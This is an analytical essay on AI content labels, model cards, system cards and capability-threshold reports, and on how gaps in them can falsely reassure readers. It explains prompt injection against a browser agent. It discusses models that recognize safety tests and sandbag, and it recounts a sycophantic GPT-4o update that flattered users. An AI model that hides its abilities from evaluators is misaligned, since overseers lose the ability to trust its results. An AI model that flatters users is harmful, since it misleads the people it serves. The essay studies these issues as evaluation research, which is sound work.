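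Suppose a platform used a detector with that 13% error rate on 1,000 pictures, 100 of them AI-made. It would label about 120 of the 900 real photographs and at most 100 AI pictures, so most of its labels would be wrong. The platform could label only the clearest cases, but then it would miss more fakes. The 13% rate comes from only fifteen photographs, and the detectors that platforms use may be better or worse.

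Metadata can lead to mistakes too. In 2024, Meta put a "Made with AI" label on photographs with small AI edits, such as an extended background. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" after people objected (Leibowicz, *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, 2024). It then adjusted the label again so that photographers who had edited a real picture with AI would feel less penalized (PetaPixel, *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again*, 2024). The metadata was accurate, since the photographers had used AI, but people took the label to mean that the whole picture was fake.

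None of these audits measured how often platforms label human-made work as AI-generated. Rijsbosch and colleagues found five posts with an AI label in which they saw no clear sign of AI. They treat these as fakes good enough to fool them, which seems plausible, but some of the labels could be wrong.

### How much trust a missing label deserves

We can use the August 2026 audit to estimate how much a missing label should have reassured someone. Of the 400 posts, 43 (about 11%) were deepfakes. Platforms labeled roughly 9% of the posts from these searches, which would leave about 364 unlabeled, including 29 deepfakes. An unlabeled post therefore had about an 8% chance of being a deepfake. This is slightly lower than the 11% for all posts, so a missing label justified a little more trust, but a reader who thought the platforms labeled every deepfake would have put the chance at zero.

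There seems to be no survey asking people what share of AI content they believe platforms label, so we can measure coverage but not how much false reassurance partial labeling creates. The closest evidence comes from Höltervennhoff and colleagues, who found that two-thirds of people thought some AI images had gone unlabeled even when none had. This suggests that many don't assume full coverage. The 18 people in their earlier focus groups liked the idea of labels but were wary of how they would work in practice. Leibowicz, however, mentions a concern among OpenAI researchers that the public might put too much confidence in signals of whether an image is authentic.

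Comparing these labeling rates with the break-even points gives a rough idea of whether partial labeling does more harm than good. The German experiment gave a break-even point of about 11% for AI pictures, based on a rise for unlabeled fakes that could be zero. If unlabeled fakes gained as much as real photographs did (0.024), the break-even point would be about 21%. The 33% labeling rate for deepfakes is above both points, though the lower end of its confidence interval is not. Science Feedback's 16.5% rate for misinformation falls between them, and the estimate of 5% for YouTube is below both.

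The break-even points from the main headline experiments were higher, at about 26% for belief and 32% for sharing. By that standard, the labeling of AI-made misinformation in October 2025 was inadequate and the labeling of deepfakes in August 2026 was borderline. But those experiments tested fact-check warnings, not AI labels. All of these break-even points also assume that people notice the labels and that the effects don't change as more content is labeled. A label hidden in a description probably does little to reduce belief in the post it's attached to, which would raise the break-even point.

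### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must add machine-readable marks to its output. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The EU gave systems already on the market until December 2 to add the marks, so all the audits above took place before the marking rule fully applied.

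The disclosure rule doesn't cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this could exempt a large share of social media users. It also doesn't cover platforms that only host what others post. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) only encourage those platforms to preserve the marks. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce serious risks to society and lists labels for deepfakes as one way to do so, but doesn't strictly require the labels. Someone could therefore post a fake flood video for fun and the platform could leave it unlabeled, possibly without either breaking the AI Act.

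The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in June 2026. AI companies that sign it agree to use both signed metadata and invisible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). This should help with screenshots, because the watermark may survive when the metadata doesn't. Indicator reports that 82 companies and other organizations had signed the relevant section by August.

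China's rules, in force since September 2025, are much broader. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, they require visible labels and metadata on all AI-generated text, audio, images and video, and they penalize removing a label or putting one on human-made work. Readers in China may therefore have more reason to treat unlabeled content as human-made, depending on how well people follow the rules. None of the audits above covers China's domestic platforms.

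California delayed its AI Transparency Act from January to August 2, 2026. The law requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to add machine-readable marks and offer the public a detection tool. Duties for large platforms and device makers will follow in 2027 and 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

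Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell readers what a missing label means, and no such duty appears in these accounts of the Chinese and Californian rules. California's detection tools come closest, since people can use them to check an unlabeled picture, but each tool covers only one company's AI. The Washington Post reports that the state's coming rules will require platforms to make any information that could show AI was involved "conspicuously available". If a screenshot has removed that information, the platform may have nothing to show.

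## What model cards report and leave out

Auditors can measure how much AI content a platform labels by uploading a known number of AI pictures and counting how many get labeled. Model cards are harder to audit because nobody has a complete list of the risks a model poses. Auditors have to use their own list, and the gaps they find depend heavily on what it includes.

Mitchell and colleagues expected cards to have gaps and gave developers several places to admit them, though nothing makes developers fill these in. Their template has a section for out-of-scope uses, inspired by the warning labels on food and toys. Developers who can't determine what harm a model might do should note on the card that the risks were "considered but remain unknown". The last section includes a question about whether the test data left out any relevant groups of people.

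### Empty risk sections

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, gives them a template for a model card. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 and looked for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. They found such sections in 64,116 cards, or 14%. In about 85% of those cards, the sections had nothing of substance. Developers had left the template's request for risk details unanswered in 52,983 cards, and most of the other cards without substance only referred readers to another card.

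That leaves 9,668 cards, or 2% of the total, that described any risk. In a snapshot from October 2022, the share was 13%. (The paper gives two different counts for 2022, and the higher one would make the share 16%.) The number of cards with risk content roughly doubled between the two snapshots, but the total number of cards grew fourteenfold.

The 2% figure gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a model that thousands of people use. Models whose cards had a separate risk section averaged about 118,500 downloads, so the cards people consult are probably better than the 2% figure suggests. That average is somewhat inflated because, when several cards had the same text, the researchers kept only the most downloaded one.

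An unanswered template is also less misleading than it might seem, because readers who reach it can see that the developer didn't fill it in. Readers of a card with no risk section see no such sign. On a card picked at random, though, the lack of a warning is almost no evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a reader thinks a model is as likely as not to have a particular problem, and suppose, generously, that the 2% of cards with risk content warn of every real problem. By the Bayesian formula for headlines, finding no warning should raise the reader's confidence that the model doesn't have the problem from 50% to 50.5%.

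Developers who do describe risks concentrate on biased output and technical failings. Rao and colleagues used a language model to sort 37,401 mentions of risk into seven categories. They did the same for 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI:

| Category | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
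| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limitations of the model | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

The biggest shortfall in model cards is their coverage of malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents, including one in which scammers used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants to Canada out of thousands of dollars. Even when a developer mentions a risk of this kind, readers may not recognize it. The card for one text-to-video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces" without connecting it to fraud.

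Sorting errors can't explain a fivefold difference, since the language model's sorting matched that of human coders on 84% of a sample of 50 risks. But the comparison doesn't show how many cards should have mentioned malicious use. The database draws its incidents from the news, which probably covers deepfake scams more than duller failures, and many models on Hugging Face are small tools that would be of no use to a fraudster.

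### Social harms

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored documents on how well they covered seven topics. The documents were 186 reports that established developers published when they released a model, and 183 later sources, mostly from outsiders. A document got 0 for a topic it didn't cover, 1 for a vague remark, 2 for a concrete result with little context, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. Developers averaged 0.72 and outside evaluators 2.62.

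The real difference is probably smaller. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for each topic, so a study of bias entered the sample because it covered bias. They included developers' reports whatever the reports covered, and gave them a zero for every topic they skipped.

The quarterly averages for developers' release reports allow a fairer comparison, between earlier and later reports of the same kind. Combined by year and weighted by the number of models, they come to:

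| Topic | 2022 (17 models) | First three quarters of 2025 (47 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Sensitive content | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Environmental costs | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Privacy | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Financial costs | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Data and moderation labor | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting has declined, particularly on environmental costs and bias. The decline is clear for environmental costs but less certain for bias, because the average bias score varies widely, from 0.32 in one quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the next, and because the mix of developers changed. The decline in bias reporting is easier to see within single companies. Meta got full marks on bias for its first three models in the sample and either 0 or 1 for the next four. Yet it got full marks on environmental costs for six of those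 seven models, so a developer can keep reporting these costs.

Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer knows how many people it hired to label data and screen disturbing material, where they live and what they earn. Just 12% of developers' reports mention this work. Outside evaluators also concentrate on famous models, so gaps in the cards of obscure ones are likely to remain.

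The scores measure whether a developer reported on a topic, not whether its tests were any good. The list also leaves out weapons and cyberattacks, which fill much of the leading developers' cards.

### Agents built on documented models

A model card may not cover the product a customer buys. Many products are now agents, which combine an AI model with other software to carry out tasks such as booking travel or updating sales records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 of the agents, the developer disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 the researchers found no information about testing by outsiders. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and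 found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries.

Almost all of these agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose makers do publish system cards. A customer could read the model's card and assume it covers the agent too. This is a property gap, because an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, its memory and the rules its developer sets. For example, in an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page for an agent to follow. In 2025, security researchers found that malicious pages could get Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, to execute commands. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluations specific to Comet.

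Compliance certificates can leave a similar gap. HubSpot, which sells business software, has them for its agents. A security firm has also tried to break into the agents, but HubSpot doesn't give the method or the results. These certificates mostly cover how a company protects data, but a customer might take them as a sign that the agent won't do anything harmful with the access it has.

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they had confirmed that something didn't exist. Few audits make this distinction. It matters here because the researchers invited every company to correct its entry but got substantive comments on only four agents, so some of the other companies may have run tests without disclosing the results.

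### Scoring the documents

*AI Transparency Atlas*, by Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), scores the public documentation of 50 models at a total cost of less than $3. Three language models vote on whether the documents cover each item in detail, only mention it or omit it. Across all the models, developers lost the most points on deceptive behavior (148 of a possible 200, or 74%), hallucinations (124, or 62%) and child safety (116, or 58%). Each of these items was worth four points per model. Energy use was worth only one, so developers could lose at most 50 points on it. The ranking therefore depends on the scheme's weights as well as on the gaps in the documents.

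The company xAI came out near the top, with about 80%. But the *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave xAI an F. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to June 2026. Timing explains only part of the disagreement, since xAI already had a D in the previous edition, from winter 2025.

*AI Transparency Atlas* measures how complete the documentation is, whereas the experts graded what companies do. The index faults xAI for publishing no data on how well its models can do AI research and for having no procedure that links dangerous test results to release decisions. Reading the 80% as a safety score would be much the same mistake as taking "not AI-made" to mean "true".

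Anthropic's ranking also depends on which topics are assessed. On the seven social topics, its reports averaged 0.51, compared with 1.18 for Meta's. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic has the best overall grade, a C+, and Meta has a D+. No company scored above a C+ on risk assessment, the area closest to what a system card covers.

### One system card, domain by domain

Many people who open a system card will read only the executive summary. The one in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, is fairly informative. It gives results for these risk domains, among others:

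| Risk domain | Result in the summary |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known weapons, but not new ones |
| Automated AI research | At or slightly above Claude Mythos 5.1, but far from replacing Anthropic's own researchers |
| Cyberattacks | At least as capable as Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every test in the card |
| Influence operations | Worse than Opus 5 in long conversations on the subject |
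| Child safety and mental health | Comparable to Opus 5 |
| Malicious requests to an agent | Refused less often than any other model tested, without the extra safeguards in the product |

For two domains, misalignment and bias, the summary gives no result that a reader could assess. Anthropic says there that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, poses a low risk of catastrophic harm, and refers to a separate report for the reasons. Anthropic also lists bias among the things it tested, but the summary notes only that the model is slightly more even-handed on political questions and otherwise includes bias in an overall verdict of "broadly comparable".

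The summary's passages on dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and harmful requests don't cover nuclear or radiological weapons, energy use, or how well the model works in different languages. Anthropic may still have addressed these topics, because a summary leaves things out by design. A reader who cared about nuclear weapons would have to search the card itself, then the separate risk report. If neither had a result, Anthropic might still have run a test without publishing the result there.

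The published results support some conclusions better than others. Anthropic writes that it has applied special safeguards for biology, so a reader can conclude that the model is dangerous enough in that area to need them. A school deciding whether the model is suitable for children learns that it is about as safe as Opus 5, which helps only if the school knows how safe Opus 5 was. The influence tests concern people who use the model to deceive others, so even an excellent result would be little evidence about whether the model manipulates its own users, for example by flattering a lonely person into staying online.

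Several of these results are unflattering, and a developer that published only its passes would have left them out. This is some reason not to assume that the results the card omits are hidden failures, but not a strong one, because a company could publish its mild failures and withhold the serious ones.

OpenAI divides the subject differently. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on health, hallucinations and how well others can monitor the model's reasoning. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses the most severe risks in three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Manipulation isn't one of them, so anyone interested in it has to look under other headings. Readers can therefore get different ideas of the main risks from different developers, just as students in the omission-neglect experiments got their idea of what matters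 in a bicycle from the description they read.

Other people's summaries of a card leave out more. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later Anthropic card, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that after writing up many of these documents, it makes sense to focus on what's new. That suits regular readers, but a newcomer could miss a risk or gap that has stayed the same from card to card.

### What readers conclude

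These audits measured what developers wrote, not how readers understood it, so we know that there's plenty of opportunity for false reassurance but not how much of it occurs. Mitchell and colleagues left the question of how people interpret cards to future work. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer says developers' safety frameworks "sound reassuring" but come with limited evidence. That's an expert's impression, and experts are presumably less likely than other readers to be misled.

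*What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that model cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. But a card could increase downloads just by explaining how to use the model, and download figures don't measure what people inferred about a risk that the card left out. Similarly, the AI Agent Index records which products have certificates but not what customers think the certificates mean.

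The closest experiments are still those on omission neglect, but they gave students short descriptions of bicycles and cars. Professional AI evaluators might be better at noticing what is missing, though a long system card could also look more complete than a short product description.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. One group would read a model card with good safety results on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and another would read a plain description of the same model with no safety results. Both groups would estimate the chance that the model is safe from misuse for manipulation, which neither document mentions. If the first group gave higher estimates, that would be the equivalent of the implied truth effect.

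Some of the increase could be justified, as in the example of careful and careless developers, so the researchers would need to tell participants enough about developers to work out a correct answer. They would also need to ask some participants how safe the model is overall before mentioning manipulation.

### Reasons for leaving risks out

Developers can fairly object that an untested model isn't necessarily unsafe. When a card omits a result because nobody ran the test, readers should keep roughly the view of the model's safety they already had, rather than treat the blank as a failure. But that view may not be favorable. Mitchell and colleagues describe a program that scores how toxic online comments are. Its first version performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users discovered. The problem is obvious in the results for each word, but a single average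 could easily have hidden it.

Nobody can test for everything. The MIT Risk Repository, which collects risks from published frameworks, lists 967, and the catalog that Rao and colleagues drew from model cards lists 2,863. Some topics have no good test. Reuel and colleagues interviewed a small number of people at AI developers in September 2025, one of whom described designing new methods as extremely time-consuming.

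This explains gaps on privacy better than gaps on environmental costs, which many developers knew how to report in 2022. Another interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" and thought companies stayed quiet to avoid looking bad. A third, asked about bias, blamed the political climate and said "it's something we downplay". That person's company ran evaluations mainly if they helped sell the product or "if regulation forces us". A developer that can't test for a major risk can still say so in the model card.

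The strongest reason for leaving results out of a model card is that some, such as details of what a model knows about pathogens, would help attackers. This reason applies to only a few risk domains, and even in those, many results can be public. For example, SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. An early version with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, though versions with full safeguards always had. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.

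SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) came out 15 days after the model and links to the full benchmark results, methods and limitations. Developers sometimes publish alarming conclusions themselves. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity in its model card.

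A developer that has to withhold something can at least say so. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions and another on considerations that its misalignment analysis doesn't cover. Readers can then distinguish a withheld result from a missing test. But if a developer withholds only bad results, readers can infer that any withheld result is bad. To prevent this, the developer would have to withhold the good results in that domain too.

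Criticism of gaps could also make developers disclose less. If critics notice only the gaps that developers admit, developers can avoid criticism by admitting none. Audits can create this incentive by accident. On the scale that Reuel and colleagues used, a developer that plainly says it didn't test for bias would earn 0 or at most 1, no more than one that vaguely says it checks for bias. The categories in *AI Transparency Atlas* don't reward candor about gaps either. The AI Agent Index does better because it records a confirmed absence separately from a lack of information.

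So far there's little sign that openness hurts developers much in the rankings. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic has the best grade for information sharing and the best overall grade, while DeepSeek and Mistral are at the bottom on both. This is partly because information sharing is one of the six areas that make up the overall grade. The interviews suggest that companies fear publishing a bad result more than leaving one out. If so, penalizing omissions would give a company that can afford the tests more reason to publish the results. A hobbyist on Hugging Face might instead publish no card at all, which was already the case for 40% of the models there.

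## What "below the threshold" covers in capability reports

To report that a model is below a capability threshold, a developer must first make at least five choices: which risk domains to examine, where to set each threshold, which tests to run, how to interpret the results and how much to publish. Each choice can narrow what the report covers, but the statement that the model is "below the threshold" usually reads the same however much was left out.

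### Choosing the risk domains

Three leading developers and two sets of public rules all use different lists of severe risks. One set of rules is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The other is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks.

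| Risk domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
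| Manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The Anthropic column shows the main threats in its August 2026 Risk Report. The OpenAI column shows the three categories of severe risk in its GPT-6.2 system card, and the Google DeepMind column is based on the September 2025 version of its framework. A "no" means the domain isn't one of the main risks on the company's list, but the company may still test for it. For example, Anthropic reports cyberattack tests in its system cards, and OpenAI looks for misalignment outside its three categories.

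Manipulation shows how much it can matter which risks a company chooses to track. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o "medium" for it, just above "low". In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. Its new framework tracked only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

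By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. It covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A chatbot that flatters one lonely person into staying online could be well below that threshold, so even Google DeepMind may have little to report about the kind of manipulation that worries parents.

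OpenAI at least gave reasons for its decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The median for risk identification, which includes deciding which known risks apply, was 16%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified.

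Those averages don't show how often companies explained why they had left out a particular risk, but the scores are too low to assume that a missing domain reflects a careful decision. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. Some frameworks, including Anthropic's, have also changed since then.

SB 53 and the EU code leave different gaps. SB 53 covers catastrophes in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. Harm to thousands of people one at a time would fall outside that definition. The EU code is broader because it lists manipulation, and developers are also asked to look for other large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society.

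Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU code, so they should be assessing manipulation even if their own lists leave it out. However, the full results go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the code requires a public summary only if it would help people assess or reduce the risks. A company that has published no result for manipulation may still have tested for it and reported the result only to the regulator.

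SB 53 relies more on what developers promise. Stelling and colleagues explain that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it's legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to promise little beyond the risks the law names. Anthropic has a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that this second framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends it as necessary for flexibility.

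### Setting the threshold

A threshold can be so high that a very dangerous model falls below it. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, with no human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. A model that could break into a few such systems with occasional hints from an expert might meet neither condition. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, "High", so a reader needs to know which of the two a model is below.

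OpenAI's definition is fairly specific for the industry. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that have no measurable definition. Several companies also judge risk relative to their competitors, so a model could go from unacceptable to acceptable because a rival released something equally dangerous.

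Developers can also move a threshold between reports. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its first Risk Report and the August 2026 one. The August report has a section on each change, but someone who reads only "below the threshold" in two news stories wouldn't know that the threshold had moved.

### A behavior that no test tracked

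On April 25, 2025, ten days after publishing the framework that left out persuasion, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In an account published that May, OpenAI said the update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, so no score supported the testers' unease, and OpenAI released the update.

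People at OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this was part of the release process. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks could have worked perfectly without revealing anything about sycophancy.

Keeping persuasion on the list might not have helped either. OpenAI's earlier persuasion tests measured whether GPT-4o could change people's political opinions, whereas the update's problem was that it agreed with people too readily. A framework can include the right risk domain and still miss a harm because its tests measure a different part of that domain.

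Tests can also become too easy to be useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning models score so high that the tests can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. Anthropic kept its "low" rating for this risk, but with less confidence than before. A model with a nearly perfect score could be just below the threshold or far above it, so Anthropic has to rely on other evidence, such as how much faster its own research is going.

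### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a safety test could behave well during the test and differently afterward. On a capability test, it could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose that one model in ten has some dangerous tendency, and that a test catches 90% of these models and never gives a false alarm. Passing the test then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. Now suppose that half of the dangerous models recognize the test and behave well. The test catches only 45% of the dangerous models, and a model that passes has about a 6% chance of being dangerous. If nine in ten dangerous models recognize the test, passing lowers the chance only from 10% to about 9%.

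Running more tests may not fix this. Ten tests with unrelated weaknesses would catch nearly every dangerous model, but if all ten share a giveaway, such as an implausibly tidy office network, a model that recognizes one as a test will probably recognize the rest.

A harmless model could also recognize a test and would have passed anyway, so recognition makes a pass weaker evidence of safety without making it evidence of danger. METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit that tests leading AI models, raised this concern in March about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In its August report, Anthropic lists as one limitation of its misalignment analysis that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

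### Three kinds of statement

In a capability report, "tested and below the threshold", "couldn't rule out crossing the threshold" and "not tested" can all sound to the public like an absence of bad news, but they justify very different conclusions.

"Below the threshold" can mean that a capability was tested and estimated to be below it. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of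 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence may well be true, but it makes a close result sound clear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but also concludes that they may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Both can be true because an early warning threshold is supposed to come well before a catastrophe, so "low risk" doesn't mean "below the threshold".

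Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote of the model's cyber abilities that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". This statement was as much about the tests as the model, because they hadn't placed it clearly above or below the threshold. OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards and security controls more, to make them suitable for a model with those abilities. It has since concluded that the model does meet the Critical threshold, so it would have been wrong to dismiss the earlier statement as legal caution.

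The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for dangerous abilities. After two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network, the institute wrote in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), "We expect to test frontier models from other labs in the future." The latest models from Anthropic and Google had not been tested this way, so the results don't show whether they could do the same. A reader might still conclude that OpenAI's models are dangerous and the others are safer. That would be very close to the implied truth effect, with a bad test result in place of the warning on a headline.

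### Agreement on the risk, doubts about the evidence

An outside reviewer can agree with a developer's conclusion and still find the evidence for it poor. Anthropic's August report put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, their October review for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

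They agreed mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Good safeguards might protect people from the next model too, but a conclusion based on limited ability stops holding as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. As with the drug test discussed earlier, a method that would probably give a "low" result for both safe and dangerous models does little to distinguish them. The reviewers' own agreement therefore has to come from what they knew about the limits of the models.

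The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were assessing the company's account of the evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions during that process.

METR (2026) had found a similar problem in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk. METR then wrote an updated review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make. So outside review can improve a public document, though people who read only the original version may never see the correction.

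Safeguards can have gaps that the developer doesn't know about. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the software classifiers that screen conversations for misuse involving known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and according to ai.rud.is it revised its earlier assessment of that risk for the worse. During those months, even someone who had read everything Anthropic had published would have trusted the safeguards too much.

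### What reaches the public

Publication narrows coverage further, because readers can't weigh evidence that the developer has removed. METR spent August to October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training and interviews with researchers. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

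Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. There is a trade-off, since publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the risk being assessed. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers would have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

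The missing evidence matters more when the result is uncertain. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can see this range, but not all the evidence that led METR to an estimate near the middle.

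Redactions can also make a developer look better than it is. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its August report, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is only one case, and Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding examples of how its monitoring fails. But a reader who assumed that the withheld examples were much like the published ones would have been too optimistic.

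SB 53 addresses part of this problem. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without giving the secret away, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A reader in California should therefore at least be able to tell a redacted result from a test that nobody ran. But the rule applies only to the documents the law requires, and a developer can still leave a topic out of those if it isn't one of the law's catastrophic risks.

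### How quickly a finding goes out of date

AISI's cyber tests show that a reassuring result about one model may mean little for the next. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy has stronger defenses and no deliberately planted weaknesses.

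GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it. Its successors never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
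| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

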